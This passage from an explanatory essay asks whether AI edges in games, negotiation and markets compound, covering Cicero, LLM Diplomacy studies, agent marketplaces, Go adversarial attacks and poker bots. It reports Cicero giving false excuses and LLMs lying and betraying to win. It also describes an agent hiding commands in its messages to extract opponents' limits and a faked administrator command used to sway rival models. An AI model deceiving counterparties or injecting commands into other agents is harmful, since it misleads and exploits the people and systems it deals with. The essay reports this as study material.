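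In a small test, Cicero's filter for messages that conflicted with its plan caught about 65 percent of them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra describes what happened once Cicero had planned to attack a player. The language model would write honest messages about the attack, and the filter would reject them all because sending them would hurt Cicero, so the player heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating. Zijlstra suggests that Cicero had learned the excuse from human players, who often say something similar after a silence.

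The excuse was false, and it helped Cicero. The honesty controls did not catch it because they compared messages with planned moves, not with past events. Nothing in this account suggests that Cicero planned the excuse when it fell silent. Cicero deceived people if deception means saying something false that misleads another player to one's own benefit, but the evidence is much weaker if deception also requires a plan to mislead. Meta's phrase "largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its next moves, but it leaves out the silences and the excuses.

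### General language models at the board

Cicero needed special training and a separate planner. Since 2025, researchers have also tried general-purpose language models at Diplomacy, and the early results were poor. In March, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that only three of the models it tested could finish a minimal single-player version. By June, Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) described full games between leading models, in which the most successful models learned to lie and betray. Other researchers still use special training. For example, *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves.

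Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text so that any language model can play the full game. Each of 12 models played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The lowest-scoring model got 29.4, close to the 29 points France would get for surviving to the 1925 limit with four centres.

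In a closer study of four models, the models failed to keep 35 to 51 percent of their promises. They usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most promises to support another power or join its attack. Some of this was probably incompetence, since the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of their orders as invalid. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which is a share of all messages, including those that contained no promise.

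The games between language models also give some evidence about coalitions. For nearly every model, relations with the other powers worsened steeply as it gained centres. That hostility is a first step toward uniting against a leader, but it doesn't stop the leader unless the rivals can also coordinate their attacks, and these opponents seldom managed to. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make Devstral-Small play France more aggressively, it won nine games out of ten instead of three.

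Weakening a coalition through talk was also difficult. In another experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change that. Lying improved a rival's attitude only 11 percent of the time, and appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did worse. Faking a command from an administrator worked 31 percent of the time but would probably fail with people.

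Alliances may also have held back the stronger player. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without talk, but by only 0.65 with it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. But each setting had only 20 games, so the change in the gap could easily be luck.

All of these models are more than a year old. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had newer ones play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret evil team tries to avoid exposure. Patel reports that they ran elaborate joint bluffs and exposed each other's conspiracies, but were still limited in long-range strategy. The models in these contests played each other, so the results don't show how well a current model would play against experienced people. Cicero's small language model makes it a poor guide to that, and persuasion experiments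 with newer models are a better one.

### Would people gang up on a known program?

One objection to Cicero's result is that its opponents did not know it was a program. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they hid its identity partly because people in earlier games without talk had tried to find the program in order to attack it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues kept the players anonymous for a similar reason. All seven powers start a game roughly equal, and six strangers could easily agree to attack the program.

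Even the most skilled program would lose to six determined opponents, each with as many units as it has. Anonymity also protected Cicero from betrayal. A person who betrays a neighbour risks revenge, and players who can't tell a program from a person have to assume that it might take revenge too. Cicero's planning method relied on the assumption that the other players did not know what type of player they were facing.

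Although Cicero played anonymously, everyone could see how many centres it had and could unite against it when it led, as they would against a human. Its 25.8 percent score already includes the effect of any such alliances. The objection concerns only the extra hostility that players might show if they knew an opponent was a program.

There is only weak evidence on whether the edge survives when people can ally against the AI. In the Diplodocus tournament, people knew that one of the seven players was a program, and it still came first, but they often could not tell which player it was. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people did recognise Cicero, and it still won most games. But each game had at most four humans and at least three copies of Cicero, so six humans could never ally against one program.

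To settle the question, an experiment would need six experienced people and one test player in every game. The test player would be Cicero in half the games and a strong human in the other half. In half of each set of games, the organisers would tell everyone that this player was a program, and in the rest they would say nothing. The games with mislabelled humans would show how much of any drop in score comes from the label alone. The organisers should also pay people according to their scores, since players on an hourly wage could attack the program for fun.

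If scores have a standard deviation of 28 points per game, about 85 games in each of the four groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 26 percent to an equal share of 14. If Cicero kept its score when labelled, the objection would fail. If Cicero and the strong human both dropped to around 14 percent, Cicero's edge in the league would have depended on anonymity, and even excellent play would not have made up for the loss of anonymity. If only Cicero dropped, it would probably be because people who know they are facing it can exploit how it plays.

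## What does a better negotiator gain?

When only two people bargain, the weaker one can't form an alliance against the stronger, but can refuse to deal. In the earlier car example, the seller will accept no less than $6,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $8,000, so a sale creates a gain of $2,000 for them to share. At a price of $7,500, the seller gets three quarters of it. If the seller holds out for $8,500, the buyer walks away and both get nothing. A poker player's winnings come entirely from the other players, whereas a negotiator who demands too much can lose the gain for both sides.

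A better negotiator may also increase the total value of a deal. Suppose an employer and a candidate have settled on a salary and then discuss working from home, which is worth $8,000 a year to the candidate and costs the employer $2,000. If they add it to the contract in exchange for a $5,000 pay cut, each ends up $3,000 better off. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests adapted from business-school negotiation courses, calls this value creation, and calls taking a larger share of the total value claiming. When price is the only issue, the total is fixed and the negotiators can only divide it.

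Researchers have trained neural networks to bargain in words since at least 2017, when Lewis and colleagues introduced a task called Deal or No Deal. According to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), later systems reached more agreements by using one component to choose the strategy and another to write the sentences, much as Cicero did. In most of the recent experiments, a single language model does both.

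### An office market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's AI model Claude bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees of its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone.

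Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because chance decided who got the weaker model, differences in results are unlikely to come from the people or their belongings. Anthropic revealed which market was real only after a survey. It was one of the two with only Opus agents. Its agents had agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to hand over the goods.

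Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so these advantages were about 13 and 12 percent. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the experiment randomised the models but not which deals took place, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

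If the two price effects simply add together, they nearly cancel, and replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the average price by 23 cents. So Opus's gain on price came from claiming a larger share of a deal's value. The extra deals may have created value, since a sale normally leaves both sides better off, but some may only have replaced deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

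How people told their agents to bargain made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

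That split could be chance, but 28 people are too few to show that users couldn't notice the difference. If 61 percent of all users preferred the Opus results, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey this size would produce a statistically significant preference only about one time in six. People may also care less about a few dollars than about whether the agent bought something they wanted. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

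The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. The agents bargained only with other agents, in a friendly market where nobody had much reason to exploit them. The experiment is good evidence that Opus out-bargained Haiku in that setting, but not that Opus would get 13 percent more from a human shopkeeper or on a $20,000 car.

### What the advantage is worth over ten trades

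Suppose a trader starts with $100 and gains 12 to 13 percent on every trade. If the trader spends the gains and puts $100 into each trade, ten trades yield $120 to $130 in all. If the trader reinvests everything, the $100 grows to between $311 and $339 after ten trades, because 1.12<sup>10</sup> is 3.11 and 1.13<sup>10</sup> is 3.39. After thirty trades, the trader who spends the gains has made $360 to $390, while the trader who reinvests them has roughly $3,000 to $3,900.

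Few people can trade in the second way. Someone who saves $12 on a $100 bicycle has a bicycle and $12. To reinvest everything, they would have to sell the bicycle at its full price, bargain for something more expensive, and keep doing this. If they spend only the savings, the growth soon stops. Spending the $12 saves another $1.44, spending that saves 17 cents, and the total savings stay below $14.

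A dealer who lives by buying and reselling comes closer, but has to pay for storage, transport and unsold stock. Like Kelly's gambler, the dealer also has to raise the stakes, by finding larger and larger deals with people whose agents are weaker, since the advantage disappears against an equally good one. The advantage also might not stay at 12 or 13 percent. If a better agent gained about $2.50 on each item regardless of price, the gains would add up but not compound.

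### Friendly agents and hard bargainers

In the largest of these tournaments, the friendlier agents closed more deals and the tougher ones got more out of each deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. Another model then rated the instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

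In the lease and job negotiations, which had several issues to trade off, warm agents earned fewer points per deal than cold agents but more points overall, because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less value for the two sides together. Closing more deals can outweigh earning less from each. In an invented example, an agent that takes 60 percent of the gain but closes only 70 percent of its negotiations averages 42 percent of the gain, while one that takes 50 percent and closes 90 percent averages 45 percent.

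The agent that claimed the most value used a trick with no close human equivalent. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept, then objected to any offer worse than that. Opposing agents rated dealing with it among the worst 4 percent of experiences. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and guarded its plans against such commands. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, so an agent can be good at both. But each negotiation was a single encounter, and Vaccaro and colleagues leave open how warmth and toughness would fare between agents that remember each other.

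Instructions mattered more in this competition than in Project Deal, where they hardly made a difference. This may be because the competitors had days to test and refine theirs, while Anthropic's employees mostly gave a brief preference in an interview. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) compared the effects of models and instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model made more difference to the outcome. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article, agents told to be ruthless still did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

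Project Swap also found a limit on what bargaining skill can achieve. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent ranked 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as the user did, where guessing would match on 50 percent. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, not because they traded badly.

### Buyers and sellers with unequal agents

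A weaker agent can cost a seller much more than a buyer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, settled about 6 percent below retail on average. Sellers with weaker agents took in 9.5 percent less than this, and buyers with weaker agents paid up to about 2 percent more.

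The retail price probably explains much of the difference. A buyer who got no discount would pay only about 6.5 percent more than the strong buyer did, while a seller could be pushed down to cost, and occasionally went lower. Any cut in the sale price also comes straight out of profit. If an item cost the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a price 9.5 percent lower removes nearly half the profit. For buyers, even 2 percent can be a large sum. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, mostly because of the houses, and the weakest buyers overpaid by roughly $30,000.

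OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals and did not earn the most. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

Some of the weaker models' losses were blunders. Some agents told the seller their budget early on, and sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget was above it. Newer models seem to have mostly stopped making such mistakes. In a supply-chain game, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that one side agreed to lose money in 22.4 percent of deals between the least capable models, 0.6 percent of deals between mid-level models and none between the strongest. So a large gap between a strong model and a weak one is a poor guide to the gap between two strong ones.

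Language models also have room to improve. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood these preferences well but often made concessions on those points without getting enough in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. In another tournament, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), the two best programs built specifically for bargaining beat language models in most comparisons, though the language models were older and had openly available weights.

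### People against AI

GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain when it negotiated only over price with business students who were finishing a negotiation course. The figure comes from 68 sessions in which Zhu, Cui and colleagues had the students sell a property to the model in a chat of up to six rounds. The same split in the car sale would give GPT-5 about $1,200 of the $2,000. The advantage is unlikely to be luck, but the students always played the seller, so the figure would overstate GPT-5's skill if the exercise favoured the buyer.

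The students did about as well as GPT-5 in a job negotiation with several issues. Over 40 sessions, they averaged 53.8 percent of the gain and GPT-5 averaged 46.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The students had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation, and half of them played each role. GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the state of the talks and planned its tactics.

In another job negotiation exercise, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87 percent of the largest possible total gain, while pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 96 percent. Two copies of one model may understand each other unusually easily, so this doesn't show how much value GPT-5 would create with a person. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies an AI that works for both sides. After two people reach a deal, the AI asks each what they want and proposes a change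 that could benefit both, which either can reject.

Some of the advantage on price may come from dishonesty. When different models bargained with each other in PieArena, a model that lied more than its opponent tended to take a slightly larger share, and one that seemed more trustworthy tended to take less. Models also often lied more when price was the only issue, probably because the other side can't check claims about costs or rival offers. A negotiator who expects to meet the same people again has more reason to avoid lying.

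People and language models can also reach similar totals with different strategies. In a trading game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of fairness, while language models made cautious offers and accepted most of the offers they received. Small models can negotiate much worse than people. In a simulated house sale, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that people settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, while several small models acting as sellers gave away their lowest acceptable price early.

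An agent that does well on average can still lose badly to one determined customer. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The students had six rounds in a fixed exercise, but a real shop's customers can keep trying until something works, then tell others how they did it.

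People may also avoid an AI when they can deal with someone else. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,234 people in which two players could make a deal and leave out a third. Humans made every decision, but labelling a player as AI reduced that player's earnings by about 18 percent. Players who made a deal with a partner labelled AI kept 5.37 points on average, compared with 5.26 for those whose partner was labelled human, a difference that could be chance. The players labelled AI therefore seem to have earned less mostly because they were left out of deals, not because they got worse terms. As a rough comparison between very different games, an 18 percent penalty would reduce GPT-5's 60.3 percent share to about 49 percent, no better than an even split.

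## Can the losing side detect the edge, learn from it or leave?

In the bargaining experiment with labelled players, people knew whom to avoid because the researchers told them. Usually nobody tells them, so someone who keeps losing to a stronger opponent first has to work out that the cause is not bad luck. They can then learn from the opponent, look for a mistake the opponent keeps making, or stop playing.

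### How long it takes to notice

A player who loses an average of 50 mbb/hand is almost certainly behind after 160,000 hands, if luck has the standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand assumed earlier. But half of all players with no disadvantage are behind at that point too, so being behind proves little. A cautious player might wait for an average loss of at least two standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of seeing one, the player needs about

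n = 8(σ/μ)²

hands. Here σ/μ is 200, which gives 320,000 hands. At 60 to 80 hands an hour, that means at least two years of full-time play. If the opponent's edge is only 25 mbb/hand, the player needs 1.28 million hands, because halving the edge quadruples the wait.

An edge can take even longer to detect in monthly business results. If a shop loses 1 percent of its sales to a rival with a better pricing program, and its sales swing by 5 percent from month to month for other reasons, the same formula shows that the owner needs 200 months of accounts, or nearly 17 years, to detect the loss. If the loss is half a percent, the owner needs 67 years of accounts, and the rival will have replaced the program many times by then.

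Better records help because the time needed to detect the edge also grows with the square of the random swings in results. If the owner can compare each month's results with those of similar shops that don't face this rival, and the comparison reduces the unexplained swings from 5 percent to 1, eight months are enough to detect the edge. AIVAT also reduces the effect of luck on poker results, but a human player could use only its correction for the cards, which would shorten the wait by about a third.

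Many people never get a comparison at all, and an edge can be hard to feel without one, as Project Deal's survey suggested.

### What Go players learned from machines

Go is the best game for measuring how humans learn from AI, because it has no luck and no hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong Go programs became available to everyone soon afterwards.

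In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

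Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game, and their novel moves improved the most. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence never seen before. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but another cause is unlikely because the change came so suddenly after decades of little progress.

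The improvement closed only part of the gap. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the separate fights on a board depend on each other. This dependence increased in professional games after 2008, when earlier programs were already improving. It changed most between 2016 and 2019, then levelled off close to that in the programs' own games. But in balanced positions, human errors still rise steadily through the late middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter the kinds of positions programs play, but they still handle them less well than the programs do. Shin and colleagues would have missed this because they graded only the first 60 moves.

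KataGo's strength depends on how many search steps, or "visits", it makes before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits per move. KataGo can make thousands, so even the best humans were still far behind after eight years of study.

Evidence from other games is more limited. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied 3,000 online chess players and found no clear link between the number of games they had analysed with AI and how well they played against people. Analysing lost games had a small positive link to performance in one statistical model, but in another the link could have been due to chance.

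Poker professionals now study with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for a chosen situation. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes this shift but does not measure how much players improved. In Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker*, the journalist Kit Chellel says people have learned from machines to play "better, more boring poker". Poker decisions are harder to grade than Go moves because a bluff may be right if a player makes it three times in ten but wrong if they make it routinely. Rivals who all study with the same solver may lose less to a machine but gain no advantage over each other.

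### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

A player who can't match a program's general skill may still find one mistake it makes every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest public Go program. They trained an attacking program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query the copy on any position to see which moves it favoured.

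The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and trained the attacker again.

This time it found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates rings of stones. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the attacker can capture it with the next move. The attack worked in 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than humans, and in 72 percent at ten million. The attacker itself still loses to human amateurs.

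A human expert also used the ring attack, without computer help, to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked Go bot. The attack worked against other strong programs too, which suggests that the weakness comes from something they share, such as learning by self-play.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tested the improved versions and two defences of their own by training new attackers against each. One of their defences alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer.

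| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attacker, which never beat the December 2023 version. But variants with a slightly different ring still worked, even though they are no harder for a human to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. A human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks.

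Extra search gave the programs some protection. One new attacker beat the nine-round version 81 percent of the time at 512 visits, but only 4 percent of the time at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Still, a single successful attacker needed much less computing than its target had used in training, from under 5 percent to 26 percent as much.

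### What carries over to games with hidden information

The Go results show that a program can be far better than people on average and still be highly exploitable. The poker and Stratego programs could be less exploitable, because their training aims more directly at an equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues name regret minimisation and DeepNash's method as possible ways to make Go programs safer, but they tested neither.

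Hidden information also makes a weakness harder to confirm. When the ring attack succeeds, a player can see why on the board, but a Stratego player who wins with a new trick may just have guessed the hidden pieces correctly. If a trick raised a player's chance of beating a program from 10 to 20 percent, the player would need about 85 games for an 80 percent chance of telling the improvement apart from luck.

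Pim Niemeijer failed to break Ataraxos's fixed strategy over 20 games, which is good evidence that an expert can't find and use a weakness in the program in that time. It is weaker evidence that no weakness exists, because Niemeijer, unlike the Go attacker, could not practise thousands of times against a copy. Go professionals had been training with AI for years before Wang and colleagues used a computer to find the ring attack.

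An opponent that changes, as Libratus did with its overnight repairs, is a harder target still.

### How poker bots make money

People have long played online poker for real money against bots, programs that make the playing decisions without a person. Poker sites forbid them. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) is an investigation of Bot Farm Corporation, a Siberian group that mathematically gifted students started. According to PokerNews's *Behind the Curtain*, the group sold its services to players and also offered bots to poker sites that wanted their tables to look busier.

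Bots earn from winnings and from rakeback, the part of the commission that sites return to regular customers. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, a blog post from a company that sells fraud detection, describes leaked data from 2020 on one ring that targeted 50 sites. The ring won $3 million across 60,000 sessions and received another $675,000 in rakeback. That comes to about $61 a session, nearly a fifth of it from rakeback. A bot that only breaks even at the table can therefore still make money if it plays enough hands.

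### How sites and players catch them

Poker sites look mainly at how an account plays, because its results take too long to show anything. Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots* reports that PokerStars caught some bots by monitoring mouse clicks, and that ACR Poker regularly changes its software to disrupt bots that read the screen. Bot makers adapt too, and by 2009 one developer had already built his bot to imitate his own clicks.

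The largest recent case began in October 2026, when members of an outside poker forum, Two Plus Two, flagged 2,587 suspicious accounts on QQPK, a site aimed mostly at Asian players. An anonymous analyst then examined 24 million player-hands from three months of the site's tournaments and concluded that about 12,000 bot accounts had played 17.5 million of them, or 73 percent (Mullan, 2026, *QQPK Poker Bot Claims*).

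That is fewer than 1,500 hands per account, far too few for winnings to reveal a small edge. The analyst instead filtered the records for suspicious patterns of play, then ran the same filters on a similar number of PokerStars tournaments and found no matches. Much looser filters flagged only three players there, all of whom looked like ordinary amateurs. Hundreds of the QQPK accounts also had names built on the same templates. Nobody has independently confirmed the total, but the PokerStars check makes it unlikely that the filters were picking out normal play.

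QQPK banned 724 accounts and promised $300,000 in compensation. In 2023, 888poker closed 161 bot accounts and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers, according to Pilkington (2026) in *Latest Gambling News*. The refunds averaged about $89, an amount that most of those players could easily have put down to bad luck. *European Business Magazine* reports that in January 2026, after a player exposed a bot farm on social media, one site banned 98 accounts within hours and returned $156,446.

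Players who lose money to bots are not guaranteed refunds, and those who investigate may get little for their work. Poker Academy's *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* describes a player who spent four months tracing more than 130 suspected bots. The site paid a reward of about $500 and did not reimburse the player's losses. Bans can also affect innocent people. ACR Poker banned eight accounts for collusion and another 25 as a precaution because they were linked to those eight.

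Players may soon find such investigations harder. In October 2026 GGPoker banned all third-party poker software, including the trackers that record hands for later analysis. Players who run it will get automatic warnings from December 1 (Miller, 2026, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban*). GGPoker also added screenshot blocking and a system to detect anomalies (Mitchell, 2026, *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*). The site said its reason was security, which is plausible given a recent case in which malware exposed players' private cards. But a coach had flagged the player at the centre of that case by reviewing 32,780 hands, and outsiders will struggle to repeat that kind of check on GGPoker.

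### Do people leave?

Reports conflict on whether fear of bots drives players away. According to Newser's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, casual players are giving up the game because they are tired of losing. But *Top Stories of 2024 #3* reports that Chellel told PokerNews almost everyone he asked knew about the bots and did not worry about them. Neither account gives the number of players before and after a bot scandal, which would be better evidence than interviews.

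Bots lose income when people leave, even if no site bans them. Suppose a bot wins 50 mbb/hand from humans, breaks even against other bots and meets both in proportion to their numbers. If 10 percent of players are bots, it wins an average of 45 mbb/hand. If 73 percent are bots, as the analyst claims for QQPK, it wins about 14, which the site's commission could easily exceed. People leaving therefore limits what bots can earn, but it protects only those who have left, because those who stay face a higher proportion of bots.

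### Which defence suits which edge

Players can detect a large edge from their own records, or a moderate one if they have played a great many rounds. To detect a small edge, people usually have to pool their records or look for suspicious behaviour, and someone has to hold the data and analyse it. Neither method helps much if the only party with full records profits from the games.

Learning works best when the rules stay the same and people can study the stronger player's methods. It takes years of practice, and in Go a large gap between people and AI remained. Looking for weak spots can overturn even a huge edge, but the opponent has to stay the same long enough for people to find and exploit them, and people usually need a copy to practise on.

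The losing side can stop further losses by leaving, whatever the size of the edge and even if nobody can explain it. But a poker player who quits gives up a hobby or an income, and a firm that stops dealing with a shrewd supplier loses whatever it gained from the trade and may have no other supplier. People also have to suspect something before they leave, so an opponent who takes a little from each of many people is the least likely to drive them away.

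## Do small advantages compound in markets and careers?

The fastest trading firms earn very little on each of many trades. Suppose someone has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and news from another market makes it worth £10.01. Several firms rush to buy at the old price while the seller rushes to cancel the offer, and the exchange processes their messages in the order they arrive. Traders call the profit from winning such a race latency arbitrage.

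Ordinary market data omit the losers of these races because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. The sample has 2.2 billion messages on shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The study found about one race a minute for each of the hundred largest companies. Over the exchange's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, that is roughly 500 races per share, or 50,000 across the hundred companies. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

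An average race is worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add about 50 cents to the cost of trading $10,000 of shares, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a broker's blog post, reports that their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide total is less certain than the London figures because it assumes that other exchanges have similar races.

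Six firms account for over 80 percent of the wins and losses, so a fast firm that loses a race usually loses to another fast firm. Winning one race does not make the next one more valuable. A firm can spend its profits on faster equipment, but so can its rivals. The gains therefore mostly add up rather than compound, though nine weeks of data can't show whether any one firm was increasing its lead over the others.

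### How much money an edge can use

The Medallion fund, run by the algorithmic trading firm Renaissance Technologies, had an edge that could compound. Its returns averaged 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Fortune (2024) puts the average after fees at almost 40 percent from 1988 to 2023.

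People know about Medallion because it succeeded, so its record could partly reflect luck. But even if ordinary funds made money in three years out of four, only about one in 7,500 would make money 31 years in a row, and hardly any of those would average returns of 66 percent a year.

The edge on each trade may still have been small. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Simons, is quoted in The 7 Circles' blog post *Renaissance* saying that cheap borrowing was an overlooked part of the fund's success. A fund that invests $10 for every $1 of its own turns a 3 percent gain, after interest, into a 30 percent gain. Borrowing multiplies losses too, so it suits only a fund whose returns are very steady.

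Medallion had about $6 billion in July 2007, according to Bloomberg. If it had reinvested everything at 40 percent a year, it would have had about $1.3 trillion by the middle of 2023. But Renaissance limits the fund to roughly $10 billion and pays out the profits every year, according to Quant Enthusiasts (2026), an anonymous newsletter. The exact limit is uncertain, but Zuckerman also mentions "a willingness to cap the fund". At 40 percent, a fund held at $10 billion earns $4 billion every year, so its gains no longer compound unless the owners find an equally good investment for the payouts.

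A fund might choose not to grow because its own trades move prices. When it buys many shares, it drives up the price it pays for the rest. In Blume and Easley's model, too, an accurate trader's wealth shifts the price and leaves less profit to make.

In an invented example, a strategy earns 60 percent a year on a tiny sum, and the return falls by 3 percentage points for every $1 billion invested. With $5 billion it earns 45 percent, or $2.25 billion. With $10 billion it earns 30 percent, or $3 billion. With $15 billion it earns 15 percent, or $2.25 billion. The owners earn the most by stopping at $10 billion, even though the strategy would still be profitable beyond that.

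Renaissance's other funds are bigger than Medallion and have done less well. In 2016, Medallion gained 25 percent after fees, while two of the others gained 21.5 and 10.7 percent, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). A larger fund can still make more money in total. Fortune (2026) reports that Millennium Management, with $83.5 billion, gained 10.5 percent in 2025. That is roughly $8 billion, twice the $4 billion that a $10 billion fund would earn at 40 percent, although 2025 was a good year for hedge funds generally.

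### Bots on prediction markets

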